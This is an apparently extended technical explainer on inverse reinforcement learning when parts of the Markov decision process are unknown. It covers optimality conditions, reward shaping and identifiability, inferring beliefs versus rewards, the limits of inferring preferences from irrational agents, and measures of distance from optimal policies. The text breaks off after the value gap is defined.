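# Inverse reinforcement learning when the states, actions and transitions are uncertain

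## Markov decision processes and what inverse reinforcement learning takes as given

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants by finding a reward function that would explain its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes this function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000) gave IRL its standard mathematical form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They intended it for teaching machines skills from demonstrations and for finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimizing.

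In the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), engineers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Most such work models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, and usually assumes that the observer knows nearly all of that model beforehand.

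### The decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) has five parts. The states are the situations the agent can be in, such as the squares of a grid. The actions are the agent's choices, such as moving up or left. The transition probabilities give, for each state and action, the chance of reaching each possible next state. The reward function R assigns a reward to each state (in some versions, the reward also depends on the action). The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives in ten steps is worth about 0.35 now.

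The Markov assumption is that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. This makes the state a sufficient summary of the past, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected total discounted reward if the agent starts in state s and follows the policy forever. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected total discounted reward if the agent starts in s, takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

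Take a world with two states, A and B, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is and "switch" moves it to the other state, both with certainty. Let γ = 0.9, R(A) = 0 and R(B) = 1, and suppose the agent switches whenever it is in A and stays whenever it is in B. From B it collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. From A it collects nothing now and then has the prospects of B one step late, so the value of A is 9. The action values follow:

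| State | Action | Next state | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 8.1 |
| A | switch | B | 9.0 |
| B | stay | B | 10.0 |
| B | switch | A | 9.1 |

In each state the agent's own choice beats the alternative by 0.9. The policy is optimal.

### When a policy is optimal

The observer in an IRL problem has the policy and lacks the rewards, so the calculation has to run with R as the unknown. Write V and R as columns of numbers with one entry per state. Let P^a be the table whose row s holds the next-state probabilities after action a in state s, and P^π the corresponding table when the agent does what its policy prescribes. The value of a state is its reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next:

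V = R + γP^π V, and therefore V = (I − γP^π)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because γ is less than 1.

Now compare the policy's action in some state with another action a. The reward for being in the state is the same whichever action the agent picks, and γ multiplies both futures alike, so both drop out of the comparison. The policy's action is at least as good exactly when it leads, on average, to next states of at least as high a value: P^π V ≥ P^a V, read row by row. Substituting the formula for V gives the condition on which the rest of the subject builds:

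(P^π − P^a)(I − γP^π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every action a

Dong and Wang (2024), in *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for a deterministic policy to be optimal. It is necessary because if one inequality fails, the agent gains by departing from its policy in that state. It is sufficient because if all the inequalities hold, V satisfies Bellman's equation, whose only solution is the optimal value function. Under that equation, the value of each state equals the best that any action achieves there. So if no single departure from the policy improves on it, no series of departures does either.

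The factor R is the unknown. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) expands the middle factor into the sum I + γP^π + (γP^π)² + …, with one term for each time step. Its entry for a pair of states is therefore the expected number of visits to the second state, starting from the first, with later visits discounted. The left-hand factor is the difference in next-state probabilities between following the policy for one step and taking action a. The product of all three, apart from the factor γ that dropped out, is the long-run gain from following the policy now instead of taking action a once and then returning to the policy.

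In the two-state world, with the rewards now unknown, an agent starting in A makes one visit to A and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted visits to B, so V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B). An agent starting in B makes ten discounted visits to B, so V(B) = 10R(B). The policy differs from "always stay" only in A, where it leads to B instead of A. The condition there is V(B) − V(A) ≥ 0, which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A). The policy differs from "always switch" only in B, and the condition there simplifies to the same inequality. The discount factor cancels, so any other γ would give the same result.

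If an agent moves to B and stays there, we can infer only that B's reward is at least as high as A's. Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B satisfy this inequality, as do 5 and 5.01. Any constant reward, including zero, also satisfies it. But a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it can't explain why the agent chose B.

### Choosing one reward among many

Ng and Russell called this surplus of solutions degeneracy. Their remedy was to add a preference among the rewards that pass the test. For each state, take the gap between the policy's action and the next-best action, measured by the left-hand side of the optimality condition. Then choose R to

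maximize the sum of these gaps over all states, minus λ times the sum of |R(s)|

subject to the optimality condition and to a bound, |R(s)| ≤ M in every state. The first term is a margin: it favours rewards under which the observed behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives, and so works against constant ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, with a weight λ that the observer picks, and it favours rewards that are zero in most states. Without the bound M the observer could make the margin as large as desired by scaling everything up.

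This can be written as a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of unknowns. The smallest of several linear expressions is not linear, so for each state we add a variable, require it to be no larger than any of the expressions, and maximize it instead.

The two-state world can be solved by hand. Each state contributes a gap of R(B) − R(A), so the objective is 2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|). The best choice is R(B) = M and R(A) = −M when λ is below 2, and zero in both states when λ is above 2. The agent's behaviour fixes only the direction of the inequality, and the observer's choice of λ and M determines the reward values. If the observer also knows that rewards are never negative, the same behaviour gives R(A) = 0 and R(B) = M for λ below 2.

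Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that every problem of this form has a critical λ, like the threshold at 2 above, beyond which the programme returns the zero reward. They suggest searching for a value just below it to get the simplest reward that still explains some of the behaviour. They also tested the method on a 16 × 16 grid with five actions, where one move in ten was replaced by a random one. Given the complete optimal policy and the true transition probabilities, the programme took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would be a perfect match up to scale), and its optimal policy agreed with the original in 94 percent of states. This is a good result under generous conditions, partly because the true reward was of a kind the programme favours. It gives little indication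 of how well the method would work for an observer with an inaccurate model of the grid.

### Soft-optimal policies

An optimal agent with a single best action takes it every time. People in the same situation choose differently on different days, and a method that requires the demonstrator to beat every alternative by a margin has no good way to handle this. Ziebart and colleagues raised that objection in 2010, and much of the later literature replaces the optimal policy with a soft-optimal one, which picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their long-run value:

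π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions b and makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter σ sets the amount of noise: as it shrinks towards zero the agent becomes exactly optimal, and as it grows the agent approaches choosing at random. The action values also change, because an agent that will choose softly tomorrow faces different prospects from one that will choose perfectly. They now solve the soft Bellman equation, written here in two parts:

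Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = σ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

The ordinary Bellman equation has a maximum over actions where the second line has the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. With σ = 1, this soft maximum exceeds the ordinary maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

There are two ways to derive these formulas. Machine-learning researchers usually add to the agent's reward σ times the entropy of its action probabilities, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. In each state, the agent then chooses the probabilities that maximize expected value plus this entropy term. Setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives the exponential form, and substituting the resulting probabilities back into the sum gives the second line of the soft Bellman equation.

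Econometricians arrived at the same exponential formula earlier, in models they call dynamic discrete choice. In 1987, John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's work on one-off choices to sequences of choices. In Rust's model, the agent receives a private bonus or penalty for each action in every period, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. It then takes whichever action is best once these shocks are included. The agent never randomizes, but the observer cannot see the shocks, so the choices look random, and their frequencies follow this exponential formula.

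Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that when the shocks have unit scale and zero mean and the entropy weight is 1, the two models imply the same action values, policy and distribution of trajectories, so we cannot tell them apart from a record of states and actions. They still explain the agent's behavior differently. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies, but concede that economists assumed Gumbel shocks that are independent over time largely for ease of computation. Some IRL methods instead put ordinary Q values into the exponential formula, which amounts to treating the randomness as error.

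In the two-state world with rewards of 0 and 1 and σ = 1, a soft-optimal agent switches about 71 percent of the time in A and stays about 71 percent of the time in B. With σ = 0.1, both figures exceed 99.9 percent. The log-odds of switching from A are 0.9 × (R(B) − R(A))/σ, so an observer can infer from the frequencies how large the difference in rewards is relative to the noise, whereas an exactly optimal agent's choices reveal only the sign of the difference. This inference requires a specific assumption about how the agent errs or varies.

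### What the observer must already know

The learner has to supply every term in the optimality condition except the reward R. In *A Primer on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Suresh describes the usual setup, in which the learner knows the expert's states, actions and transition probabilities and assumes the expert is rational. Most methods also treat the discount factor as given.

Knowing the states means having the full list of them and being able to tell which one the agent is in.

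The condition only compares the agent's choices with the options it turned down, so applying it requires knowing which actions were available. If the agent cannot leave B, its staying there is no evidence that it likes B.

The transition probabilities also have to cover those rejected options, although an agent's behavior doesn't show where an action leads if the agent never takes it. Observers can estimate the probabilities from recorded trajectories in which each action does occur. Komanduru and Honorio prove that on the order of n² log(nk) samples, for n states and k actions, are enough to find a reward that makes the policy optimal in the true process, provided that some reward makes it strictly better than its alternatives. The smaller that advantage, the more samples are needed. Model-free methods work directly from the recorded transitions instead of a table of probabilities. In either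 case, the standard treatment assumes that the same probabilities describe both what actions lead to and what the agent believes they lead to. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust consider it a strong one.

Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the agent acts optimally, in either the exact or the soft sense. Suppose the agent in the two-state world always switches between A and B. Switching is optimal in A only if R(B) ≥ R(A), and in B only if R(A) ≥ R(B), so only a constant reward fits, and Ng and Russell's programme returns zero. An observer who trusts the assumption must conclude that the agent is indifferent between the states. The agent might instead be making a mistake in one of the states, or have goals in both. Zhu and colleagues address the second possibility in behavioural experiments, where an animal pursues a series of subgoals,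 by dividing the record into segments and fitting a separate reward to each.

A puzzle from Dong and Wang shows how much the standard assumptions exclude. An agent moves around a grid with one blocked square. The observer sees the agent's policy but knows only that the blocked square belongs to a known candidate set. In their worked example, the grid is 5 × 5, and the agent starts in the lower-left corner and heads for a reward of 1 in the upper-right. Each move has a 30 percent chance of going in a random direction. Two neighbouring squares are covered, and one of them is blocked.

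If an arrow in the policy points from an adjacent square into one of the covered squares, that square is probably the open one, since an agent heading for the corner has little reason to walk into a wall. Ng and Russell's programme cannot use this evidence because it treats only the reward as unknown. Here the observer may know the reward but doesn't know the list of states. Every transition table P^a is therefore unknown too, because moves towards a blocked square end somewhere else. Dong and Wang use the name generalized inverse reinforcement learning (GIRL) for the wider problem in which any part of the MDP may be unknown and the observed policy may contain errors.

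## What an observed policy can reveal about rewards and transitions

An unknown part of an MDP is identifiable if unlimited data on the agent's behaviour, together with the stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, treat a theory of the agent as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. If the function returns the same policy for two rewards, no algorithm can use the policy to tell them apart, however much data it has. Skalse and Abate hold the transition probabilities and the discounting fixed. In the generalized problem, where any part of the MDP may be missing, these are inputs as well, so many more combinations lead to the same policy.

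### Counting the unknowns

On a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, an observed policy provides 75 independent numbers, but the observer is trying to infer 2,501. The policy provides 75 because each of the 25 states has four action probabilities that add up to one, so three of them are free. The unknowns are 100 rewards, one for each state-action pair; 2,400 transition probabilities, because each pair has 25 next-state probabilities, of which 24 are free; and the discount factor.

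The count is only a rough guide. If we know that every move succeeds with one fixed probability and otherwise goes in a random direction, the 2,400 transition numbers shrink to one. If the reward depends only on the state, its 100 numbers shrink to 25. But we get the 75 numbers from the policy only when the agent varies its choices. An optimal agent with a single best action in each state gives us one of 4²⁵ possible tables, or 50 bits of information.

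We can also learn the transitions from recorded trajectories, as long as each action keeps occurring in each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that a soft-optimal agent meets this condition whenever it can get from any state to any other. But the trajectories show only the real transitions. The agent chose its actions based on the transitions it believed in, and we cannot read those off a record of where it went.

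### Known transitions and reward shaping

Suppose for now that the agent is soft-optimal, that it believes the real transitions, and that the observer knows them along with γ and σ. Taking logarithms of the soft-optimal policy gives σ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Replacing Q by reward plus discounted future value and rearranging, we get

R(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The observer knows the first term on the right and the probabilities in the last, but not the state values V. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of these values, exactly one reward produces them and makes the observed policy soft-optimal. In the grid, this leaves 25 free numbers, one per state, which is the difference between the 100 rewards and the 75 numbers that determine the policy.

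Now take two rewards that produce the same policy and subtract one formula from the other. The logarithms cancel. Writing Φ for the difference between the two value functions,

R₁(s,a) − R₂(s,a) = Φ(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′)

So any two rewards that fit differ by a term of this form. Conversely, adding such a term to a reward leaves its soft-optimal policy unchanged. To see why, consider Q(s,a) + Φ(s) as candidates for the new action values. With these values, the soft maximum in each next state s′ rises by Φ(s′), and after discounting and averaging, this increase cancels the last part of the added term. The candidates therefore solve the new soft Bellman equation, and since its solution is unique, they are the new action values. Every action in a state gains the same amount, Φ(s), and soft-optimal probabilities depend only on the differences between action values in that state.

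This is reward shaping, and Φ is called the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with showing that, in dynamic discrete choice, shaping is essentially the only ambiguity in the reward. The reward is more ambiguous when the agent is exactly optimal, because we see only which action ranks highest.

The two-state world shows what shaping can do. Let the potential be 0 in A and −10 in B, with γ = 0.9:

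| State | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | 0 |
| A | switch | 0 | 9 |
| B | stay | 1 | 0 |
| B | switch | 1 | −9 |

An agent with the original reward is rewarded for being in B, while an agent with the shaped reward gets nothing for being there but receives 9 for moving from A to B and would receive −9 for moving back. Both go to B and stay. If they are soft-optimal with σ = 1, both leave A 71 percent of the time, and no amount of data from this world can distinguish them.

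If we exchange the two actions in A, so that "stay" leads to B and "switch" keeps the agent in A, the two rewards predict opposite behaviour, even though they fitted the original behaviour equally well. Under the original reward, the optimal choice is "stay" in both states, which takes the agent to B and keeps it there. Under the shaped reward, the optimal choice is "switch" in both states. The agent then collects 9 every step in A, and if it starts in B, it accepts a reward of −9 to leave.

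The problem arises because the shaping term contains transition probabilities, which cancel only under the same transitions that the observer used to compute the term. Ng, Harada and Russell avoided this by attaching the bonus to the next state the agent reaches. An agent that receives a reward of 9 for arriving in B, whatever it pressed, still behaves sensibly after the exchange. But an observer who fits a table of rewards by state and action cannot tell whether the agent was rewarded for arriving in B or for what it pressed.

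In the extreme case, V is zero everywhere and the reward is σ log π(a|s), which fits the observed policy perfectly but only restates it. Cao and colleagues point out that many popular methods come close to this because they tacitly assume that the demonstrator is myopic. Rawat and Rust describe a simulation by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a four-legged robot "ant". A method whose learned reward depended on the training dynamics failed completely once two of the ant's legs were disabled. A method with a separate shaping term learned a reward that still allowed the ant to learn to crawl. The second method's guarantee requires deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state.

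### A second environment

Observing agents with the same reward in different circumstances can remove the ambiguity. Suppose a second soft-optimal agent has a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9 and faces either the original reward or the shaped reward above. Under the original reward it leaves A 62 percent of the time, because the prospect of B matters less to it. Under the shaped reward it leaves 99 percent of the time, because it receives the 9 immediately. The first agent behaves the same way under both rewards, so it is the second agent's behaviour that shows which reward they share.

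Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem. The reward formula holds for each agent, and the reward is the same, so the right-hand sides must be equal. For each action a this gives

(I − γ₁P₁^a) V₁ − (I − γ₂P₂^a) V₂ = σ log π₂(a|·) − σ log π₁(a|·)

The subscripts mark the two environments, and the right-hand side is a column of known numbers. These are linear equations in the two unknown value functions, with 100 equations for 50 unknowns in the grid. They can never determine one direction, because adding a constant to the reward raises both value functions by constants and does not change behaviour. By the theorem, the reward is identifiable up to that constant if every other direction is determined, in the sense that Cao and colleagues call "value-distinguishing".

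Their condition is awkward to check. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replace it with an equivalent condition that can be checked in a few lines of code. The test stacks the left-hand-side matrices for all actions and computes the rank, which is the number of independent equations. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. With three agents in three environments, the required rank is 3n − 1. If only the discount factor varies, it is enough to check that the stacked differences between the actions' transition tables have rank n − 1. Rolland and colleagues note that this is also the condition for recovering a state-only reward from a single agent, if such a reward exists.

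Generic environments satisfy the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 in all 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions. A 100-state grid also satisfied the condition when 20 percent of one agent's moves and 40 percent of the other's went to a random neighbour.

Real environments often contain something the agent cannot influence, such as the weather or the state of the market, and then the condition fails no matter how many agents we observe. For example, a bonus for sunny days doesn't change an agent's decisions, because they don't affect the weather. In a windy grid with 400 states, Rolland and colleagues found that each additional agent narrowed the set of possible rewards up to the fourth agent, but further agents did not narrow it any more. The reward was still not identified, but any reward that fitted the four agents gave the optimal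 policy under wind patterns that none of them had faced.

Rolland and colleagues prove that this kind of transfer works if and only if observing an agent in the new environment would add no information about the reward. In a model of a firm choosing how much to invest, with 400 combinations of capital and productivity, two observed environments gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. The rewards that fitted the observed behaviour still predicted what the firm did in a third environment with far more volatile productivity. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), they could recover it exactly.

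These results require accurate transition tables, because small errors can make dependent equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin based on how far the estimated equations are from losing another independent equation, and this margin must grow with the estimation error. More importantly, both agents must have the same reward and believe the true transitions of their own environments. If an agent moved to a windier grid but still acted as if there were no wind, the calculation would be wrong.

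### Beliefs and desires

An agent that maximizes expected reward will value trying a door at 5 if the reward behind it is 10 and the agent believes it will open half the time. It will assign the same value if the reward is 20 and it believes the door will open a quarter of the time. An observer who sees the agent give up a certain reward of 4.90 to try the door can infer that the product of the believed probability and the reward is at least 4.90, but can't determine either one from that choice.

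In the two-state world, let "switch" succeed with probability q and otherwise leave the agent where it is. With rewards of 0 and 1, the value of B is still 10, and the value of A is 9q/(0.1 + 0.9q), which is 9 when q = 1 and about 4.7 when q = 0.1. The value of A is below 10 for every q, so trying to reach B is optimal for any q above 0. An exactly optimal agent therefore behaves the same whether it thinks the switch nearly always works or nearly never works, so here we cannot learn anything about q from its behavior, even when we know the rewards.

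A soft-optimal agent gives us frequencies, which do depend on q. Write ΔR for R(B) − R(A). Solving the soft Bellman equation gives the log-odds of switching from A as

γqΔR / (σ(1 − γ + γq))

and the log-odds of staying in B are the same. So the whole policy comes down to one number, which has to serve for two unknowns. With γ = 0.9 and σ = 1, all of these pairs produce an agent that leaves A 71 percent of the time:

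| Believed chance that "switch" works | ΔR that fits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 10.9 |

If we knew ΔR, we could determine q. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that takes this approach. The server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so with some restrictions on the form of the server's beliefs, we can infer from the choice of serve direction how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning.

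The reward σ log π(a|s) contains no transition probabilities, so it makes the observed policy soft-optimal whatever those probabilities are. As long as the reward may take any value for each state and action, no observed behaviour can rule out any belief about the transitions.

A theorem by Leonard Savage seems to conflict with this, because it derives both an agent's beliefs and its desires from its choices. *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) considers an agent that ranks acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world. A "state of the world" here is a full description of the facts the agent is unsure of, such as whether it will rain, rather than a position in an MDP. Savage proved that if the ranking satisfies seven postulates, the agent ranks acts by expected utility, with exactly one probability distribution over the states of the world and a utility function that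 is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

The uniqueness of the probabilities in Savage's theorem depends on a convention that a consequence has the same utility in every state of the world. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning a dollar if it rains and winning a dollar if it doesn't. The theorem assigns rain a probability of one half. But if a dollar is worth twice as much to this person on a wet day, perhaps because they would need a taxi, the indifference means that they put the chance of rain at one third. Their choices still satisfy all seven of Savage's postulates. In general, we can multiply the utilities in a state by any positive number, divide its probability by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one, without changing any choice.

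In 1983, Karni, Schmeidler and Vind addressed this problem by adding evidence about how the agent would rank the same prospects if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities. Since those probabilities are given, the rankings show how utility varies between states, and the agent's actual choices can then show its beliefs. Inverse reinforcement learning usually has no such evidence. It also cannot easily use Savage's convention, because its purpose is to find the differences in value between states. In addition, the agent in a grid chooses among only four actions, whereas Savage's agent ranks every conceivable act.

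### Recovering beliefs from choices over time

Economists have found conditions under which sequences of choices distinguish an agent's preferences from its beliefs about transitions. *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) drops the assumption of rational expectations from the dynamic discrete choice model. It assumes that the observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the private shocks, and that the agent's beliefs do not change over time. Its main result concerns agents with a deadline. As the deadline approaches, their choice probabilities change but their beliefs and preferences don't, so each period adds new equations without adding unknowns.

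In the two-state world, for example, suppose the agent collects a reward in each of a fixed number of periods. In the last period its action has no consequences, so it chooses at random. One period earlier, the log-odds of switching from A are γqΔR/σ. One period before that, they are multiplied by 1 + γ(1 − q), which doesn't depend on the reward difference. With γ = 0.9, this factor is 1 if the agent thinks the switch always works, 1.45 if half the time, and 1.81 if one time in ten. An agent that trusts the switch can move to B as easily next period, so switching now gains it only one extra period there. An agent that doubts the switch might be stuck in A for a while, and the more time is left, the more reward it would lose.

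Without a deadline, the choice probabilities are the same in every period, so the observer cannot learn from changes in them. An and colleagues then require an additional state variable that enters the agent's utility linearly and whose transitions the observer knows. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes this as the stronger restriction that agents have rational expectations about that one variable. The observer therefore has to know the agent's beliefs about this variable to infer the agent's other beliefs.

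An and colleagues applied their method to a long-running American household survey, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, to study whether married women took paid work. They found that households overestimated the chance of their income rising when it was low and of it falling when it was high. In their simulations, correcting these beliefs made women in low- and middle-income households more likely to work and women in high-income households less likely. These findings are plausible, but the method attributes to beliefs whatever the assumed form of preferences can't explain, so a household with an unusual attitude to the future could appear to misjudge its income.

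Mistaken beliefs about rivals raise the same problem. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020) studied how McDonald's and Burger King expanded in the UK and found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased. When they assumed the beliefs were correct, they greatly underestimated the effect of competition.

### When the agent may also make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the agent acts optimally given its beliefs, apart from noise of a known form. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and errors. The observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy, and has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) is that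 policy.

Any reward is consistent with the observed policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and returns that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever an agent does to help, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward consistent with everything observed.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. A planner that has the whole human policy written into it looks contrived, and one would expect Occam's razor to remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, and argue that it fails here. Three degenerate explanations need only the policy π and a few more lines of code:

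- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that same reward.

For any correct explanation (p, R), running p on R gives π. A short addition therefore turns a program for that explanation into a program for any of the degenerate ones, so the degenerate explanations are never much more complex than the simplest explanation that fits.

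The negated reward may be more troubling, because a helper that gets the sign wrong and optimizes the reward competently will do the opposite of what the agent wants. If (p, R) fits, so does −R together with a planner that flips the sign of its input and then applies p. In the two-state world, the agent that goes to B and stays could be pursuing a reward there, or it could dislike B and plan so badly that it always seeks out what it dislikes. The two descriptions differ by a couple of minus signs. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because both pairs produce the same behavior in all of them.

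The theorems hold only up to a constant that depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in some contrived languages the true explanation is the shortest. They restrict the result to languages that can express the simple conversions briefly, which seems fair, since building the right answer into the language would amount to assuming it. Their claim that the true explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones is weaker, because it is a conjecture supported by examples. An account of someone's biases has to contain many particular facts, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree across cultures about which choices are irrational, and even one person's view can change from day to day.

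One possible reply is that the shortest program for a human policy might contain something like a set of goals and a procedure for pursuing them, since that is how brains produce behaviour. An observer could then look for the goals inside the program instead of scoring every pair that gives the right output. This reply has some force against the planner with the policy written into it, because that planner's code would contain the real goals. But the observer would need a way to recognize goals in a program, and would still not know the sign of the reward.

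Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly infer what others want and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a normal mistake, and that an algorithm needs some of these "normative assumptions" too. The assumptions might not need to be elaborate. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one early attempt that starts with a noisily rational planner and then adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. An observer who assumes that people get what they want more often than they get its opposite can rule out the negated reward.

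An observer who knows exactly what mistake an agent makes may still be unable to infer enough about its reward to work out its optimal policy. Skalse and Abate prove this for agents that discount hyperbolically, so that a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt), for some positive k, instead of γᵗ. Psychologists consider this a better description of people. In Skalse and Abate's example, with k = 1, the agent gets a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for enjoying the results. Beforehand, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. Once it has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it doesn't exercise. If the agent is soft-optimal and discounts exponentially, the observer can infer enough to work out the optimal policy, because every reward that fits the agent's behaviour is a shaped version of the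 true one and has the same optimal policies in that environment.

### Fixing the reward by assumption, and predictions that don't need it

When the transitions are known, the usual solution in economics is to assume that we know the reward of one action in every state, called the anchor action. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor was replacing the engine, at a known price. Kang gives the proof. Suppose the anchor action's reward is zero. Putting that action, a₀, into the reward formula gives

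V(s) = γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a₀) V(s′) − σ log π(a₀|s)

This gives one linear equation per state with V as the only unknown, and the system has exactly one solution because γ is less than 1. Once we have V, the reward formula gives the rewards of all the other actions.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalization that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". Kang is right about the fit, since some shaped version of the true reward always satisfies the anchor. But Rawat and Rust are right once the observer wants to predict anything. In the two-state world, the anchor sets the reward for staying put to zero. If the true reward is 1 for being in B, this anchor selects the shaped reward in the earlier table, under which the agent pressed "switch" forever after we exchanged the actions in A.

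Some predictions are correct whichever reward we choose. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) for the result that certain counterfactuals are identifiable even though the reward is not. The simplest case is a tax or bonus of a known amount that doesn't change the transitions. If two rewards differ by a shaping term, they still differ by the same term after we add the same bonus to both, so they predict the same new policy. Doubling the reward for one action can change that difference, so the two rewards may no longer predict the same policy. In the table, twice the original reward for "switch" in A is still 0, while twice the shaped reward is 18.

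The argument for bonuses depends on correct transitions, and it fails if the observer is wrong about the agent's beliefs. Suppose the soft-optimal agent that leaves A 71 percent of the time now gets a bonus of 1 for each period it spends in B. If it believes that "switch" always works, its ΔR before the bonus is 1, and it will now leave A 86 percent of the time. If it believes that "switch" works one time in ten, its ΔR before the bonus is 1.9, and it will now leave A 80 percent of the time.

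## Measuring how far an observed policy is from optimal

An observer who allows for mistakes must measure how large they are, and their size depends on the agent's reward function. In the two-state world, an agent that always switches makes its mistake in whichever state has the higher reward. Unknown transitions cause the same problem, because whether a move is a mistake depends on where it leads. Dong and Wang therefore need a measure of the discrepancy between the observed policy and the optimal one, even though the missing parts of the MDP leave the optimal policy unspecified.

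The observer can only measure how far a policy is from optimal under a guessed reward and guessed transitions, and then compare guesses. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it gets a perfect score on most measures unless the observer excludes it in some other way.

### The distance between two policies

Dong and Wang write a policy π as a policy matrix Π, a table with a row for each state and a column for each action, whose entries are the action probabilities. They define the distance between two policies as the Frobenius norm of the difference between their matrices:

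d(π₁, π₂) = ‖Π₁ − Π₂‖_F = √( Σ_s Σ_a (π₁(a|s) − π₂(a|s))² )

This is the straight-line distance between the two matrices when their entries are treated as coordinates, so it is a metric. It is zero only for identical policies, it is the same in both directions, and the distance between two policies is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

If two deterministic policies choose different actions in a state, their matrices differ in two entries of that state's row, because each policy has a 1 where the other has a 0. Each entry adds 1 to the sum, so policies that differ in k states are √(2k) apart, which is 1.41 for one state and 3.16 for five.

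Comparing two policies in this way requires no knowledge of rewards, transitions or discounting, and rescaling the reward doesn't affect the result. The distance is therefore a convenient objective to minimize when parts of the MDP are unknown. But it doesn't account for how often the agent visits a state or how much an error there reduces the return.

It also handles ties poorly. On an open 5 × 5 grid with reliable moves and a goal in the upper-right corner, "up" and "right" are equally good in 16 of the squares. That gives 65,536 deterministic optimal policies, not counting choices at the goal, and two of them can be √32, or about 5.7, apart. It makes more sense to compare the observed policy with the nearest optimal one, which Dong and Wang's method searches for. An optimal agent that always makes the same choice in a given square then gets a distance of zero. However, their method considers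 only deterministic optimal policies. An agent that tosses a coin at each of the 16 ties loses no expected reward, but its distance from the nearest of these policies is √8, the same as for four outright errors. An action that is only a thousandth of a point worse than the best one also counts as a full error.

### The value gap

The value gap is the expected discounted reward that the agent loses by following its policy π instead of an optimal one. Writing V⋆ and Q⋆ for the optimal state and action values, the gap from state s is

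G(s) = V⋆(s) − V^π(s)

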